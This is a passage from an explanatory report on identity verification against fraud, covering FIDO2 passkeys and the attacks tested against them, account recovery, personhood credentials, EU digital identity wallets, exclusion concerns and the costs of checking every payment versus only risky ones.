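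In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) tested two ways around this. FIDO2 is the technical standard behind passkeys. In one attack, a corrupted device generated keys that the attacker already knew. In the other, the attacker altered the browser's list of trusted certificate authorities so it accepted a false site as genuine. Both require tampering with the victim's equipment, which is much harder than cloning a voice. Berladskyy and Aßmuth concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

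The private key doesn't always stay on one device, though. To protect people who lose their phones, Apple and Google copy passkeys to their cloud services in encrypted form, as *SoK* (2024) explains, and Apple does so by default. These copies make the customer's bank login depend partly on how Apple or Google handles someone who claims to have lost everything. A company can avoid this for its administrators by issuing them hardware keys that never copy the private key.

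### What a key cannot prove

A key proves that the person logging in controls the device that was enrolled earlier, but not who enrolled it. If ABN AMRO had issued a passkey for each of the 47 accounts that a man in Amsterdam opened in other people's names, he would have held 47 valid passkeys. Enrollment still needs identity proofing, which the strictest US standard requires an agent to supervise.

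Replacing a lost key raises the same question. *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication* (2021) compared 12 recovery methods without testing them on users. Some relied on passwords, which brings back the weakness that passkeys are meant to remove. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, recommends registering a second device in advance. *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* calls this neither practical nor cost-effective. That may be true for an ordinary shopping account, but not for a large company. At $30 each, spare keys for 10,000 employees would cost $300,000, a tiny fraction of what MGM lost.

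A key also does not protect a genuine user who has been deceived. In authorized payment fraud, the account holder logs in properly and sends the money herself. The Arup employee in Hong Kong would have passed a passkey check on each of his 15 transfers.

A cryptographic key would have helped Arup if the company had required the chief financial officer to sign every payment instruction with his own. The fraudsters could copy his face from public videos, but they could not have produced his signature. Signatures are better than call-backs in some ways, since they take seconds and work across time zones. But they need preparation, and a company with 2,000 suppliers would have to collect a key from each and confirm that it came from the right firm, perhaps by calling the number on file. Signatures also fail when the person giving the order has been deceived, as may have happened at the Italian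 bank Fideuram.

### One visit, many uses

An agency can check someone carefully in person once and then issue a digital credential that she can reuse. This spreads the cost of each visit over many transactions, which would reduce the expense that Social Security faced. If one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent and each credential covers 20 transactions, an agency needs about 560 visits to stop one fraud, instead of 11,000. At $31 a visit, the cost per transaction falls to $1.55.

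Mistakes at enrollment become more serious, however, because an impostor who gets past the clerk once holds a credential that works until somebody cancels it. Enrollment therefore deserves more care than an ordinary visit. Staff could compare the applicant with an older photo on file and read the chip in her passport, and the agency could write to her existing address before the credential starts working. The office also has to be as strict about replacing a credential as it was about issuing the first one, or fraudsters will ask for a replacement.

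### Personhood credentials

Some services don't need to know who a user is, only that she is a person and hasn't already signed up many times. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, check that each applicant is a real person and give her at most one credential. She can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites cannot link her accounts even if they cooperate with the issuer.

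The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge strong cryptography. The cryptographic assumption is probably safer. The offline check can fail in all the ways an in-person visit can, and phones run software, in which AI models are increasingly good at finding flaws.

Personhood credentials would do little against the frauds that cost companies the most. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential does not establish the holder's legal identity, so a fraudster posing as a chief executive could present his own genuine credential. The credentials are much better suited to stopping floods of automated requests. A benefits office could accept one booking per credential to keep a single program from filling its calendar. A phone line could give priority to AI agents that carry proof of a real person behind them, and block that person's agents after abuse.

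People can also sell or lend their credentials. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that participants in Idena, an earlier scheme that verified people with simultaneous online tests, rented their keys to others. If a credential rents for $25, the median price per worker in the February sample of tasks on RentAHuman, filling 100 appointments costs $2,500. Sending 100 people to stand in a queue would cost the same, but would expose them to cameras. Short expiry dates and repeated checks would raise the price, but would also burden honest users.

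Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe for *Personhood Credentials*. Several compared enrollment to opening a first bank account and trusted a bank official more than their own browser at home. Others objected to the travel, including one on the American west coast who would have had to visit an iris scanner. Participants generally preferred government identity documents as the basis for a credential. The paper also reviews existing systems and finds that account recovery is a weak point. Users of BrightID, which verifies people through their social connections, could permanently lose an account if they hadn't set up recovery contacts in advance.

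About two-thirds of the interviewees had a background in technology, so the public would probably find such systems harder to use than they did.

### Government wallets in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest toward a government version. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer residents at least one free digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official identity data, by the end of 2026. A bank could ask for a credential from the wallet instead of a photographed document and a selfie. A stolen copy of someone's identity card would then be useless to a fraudster without the key in the victim's wallet.

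From December 24, 2026, any organization must register before requesting the data. The wallet can then check who is asking, which should make it harder for a fake bank to collect identities.

Privacy is less settled because, as Porcelli explains, websites can recognize a credential that a user presents more than once. Wallets can reduce this by holding several copies and using each only once, but a website and the issuer could still identify the user by comparing records. Porcelli proposes an intermediary that checks the wallet and issues a limited number of tokens, with one to be used per website. The intermediary signs the tokens using blind signatures, which don't require seeing them, so it cannot recognize them later. The limit per person depends on a wallet feature that is not yet available, and the tokens don't hide a user's network address.

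A simpler application is closer to use. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make an age verification tool available by the end of the year. The tool lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their names.

The United States has no national equivalent, although some states issue digital driver's licenses. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of those, and note that British Columbia already issues something similar.

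### Privacy and exclusion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to limiting each person to one credential, even when zero-knowledge proofs hide the holder's name. He warns that all of a person's activity might end up "under a single public identity", as quoted by Biometric Update. According to DL News, he argues that pseudonymity generally depends on having several accounts. For example, a person needs them to keep her political writing apart from her professional life.

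Adler and colleagues partly answer this by proposing many issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. With five issuers, a person could hold five accounts on a site, still far too few for a bot farm. Websites could also allow several accounts per credential. But the proposal depends on websites accepting more than one issuer, and a large platform may find it easier to accept only the government's credential.

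A single issuer would also have a lot of power, which one of Ide and Sharma's participants worried it could later abuse. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Audits and published code help against secret tracking, but they don't force a government to issue a credential.

Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is worse, because websites that can't tell people from programs will demand identity documents. Some evidence supports this. Porcelli cites research on American states that require age checks, where one provider serves more than 60 percent of the websites that verify visitors and often asks for face photos and government IDs. A credential that proves one fact without revealing the holder's name would improve on that.

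The objection about exclusion is harder to answer with better cryptography. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Others have documents but no suitable phone, or cannot use the app without help. India's Supreme Court has ruled that banks may not require Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, for opening an account.

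The usual reply is to keep another route open for people who can't use the credential, but if its checks are lax, fraudsters could use it to avoid the credential. The best options are a staffed counter and a supervised station in a library or post office, where people don't need a phone or technical skill. These cost much more per visit than a digital check, but only people who can't use the credential would need them. An agency that closes its counters because most people have digital wallets will have to either shut some people out or accept weak evidence from them.

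### Checking everything or only what looks risky

An organization can apply a strong check to every transaction or only to those with warning signs. Suppose a company makes 20,000 payments a year, 1,000 of which involve a new payee, a large sum or a change of contact details. Ten payments are fraudulent, and nine of them are among the 1,000. At ten minutes a call, calling back on every payment takes 3,333 hours, and calling back on only the risky ones takes 167. The extra 3,167 hours catch at most one more fraud. At $30 an hour they cost $95,000, so they are worthwhile only if the average fraud is larger than that. Too many checks can also make each one weaker, as happened in the Patco case, where the bank overused its security questions.

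To catch split payments, a company should add up what it sends to the same recipient over several weeks. A new payee is a better trigger for a check, because a thief usually needs the money to go to an account the company has never paid. A change of phone number or email address also needs its own check, but a system that looks only at payments will miss the change.

Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, and its experience supports such triggered checks if they are strong. In a study published in 2019 with two American universities, a prompt on the user's phone stopped 99 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 90 percent of targeted ones. Questions about what the user knew, such as where she had last logged in, stopped as few as 10 percent of phishing attacks. Even the phone prompt often needs a fallback, because 38 percent of users didn't have their phone with them when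 Google asked. The study could count only attacks that Google had identified.

The best evidence for checking nearly everything comes from European payments, where each check takes little effort. EU law requires two independent proofs of identity for most electronic payments. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too, so the rule explains only part of the gap.

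Even this system exempts some low-risk payments, but the exemption depends on the provider's fraud rate. A payment provider can skip the check on online card payments of up to €500 only if fraud accounts for no more than €1 in every €10,000 of such payments, so it loses the exemption if its screening fails. Companies could similarly call back on more payments after each fraud their triggers miss.

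Some steps have to cover everyone because no one can identify the risky cases in advance. An examiner can't tell beforehand which student will cheat, and a voter whose choice left no paper record can't create one after the election.

The weakness of triggered checks is that nobody knows how much fraud they miss. Social Security could have estimated this by checking a random sample of 1,000 phone claims that its software did not flag. If all 1,000 had been genuine, it could have been 95 percent confident that fraud made up less than about 0.3 percent of the unflagged claims. At $31 a visit, the checks would have cost $31,000.
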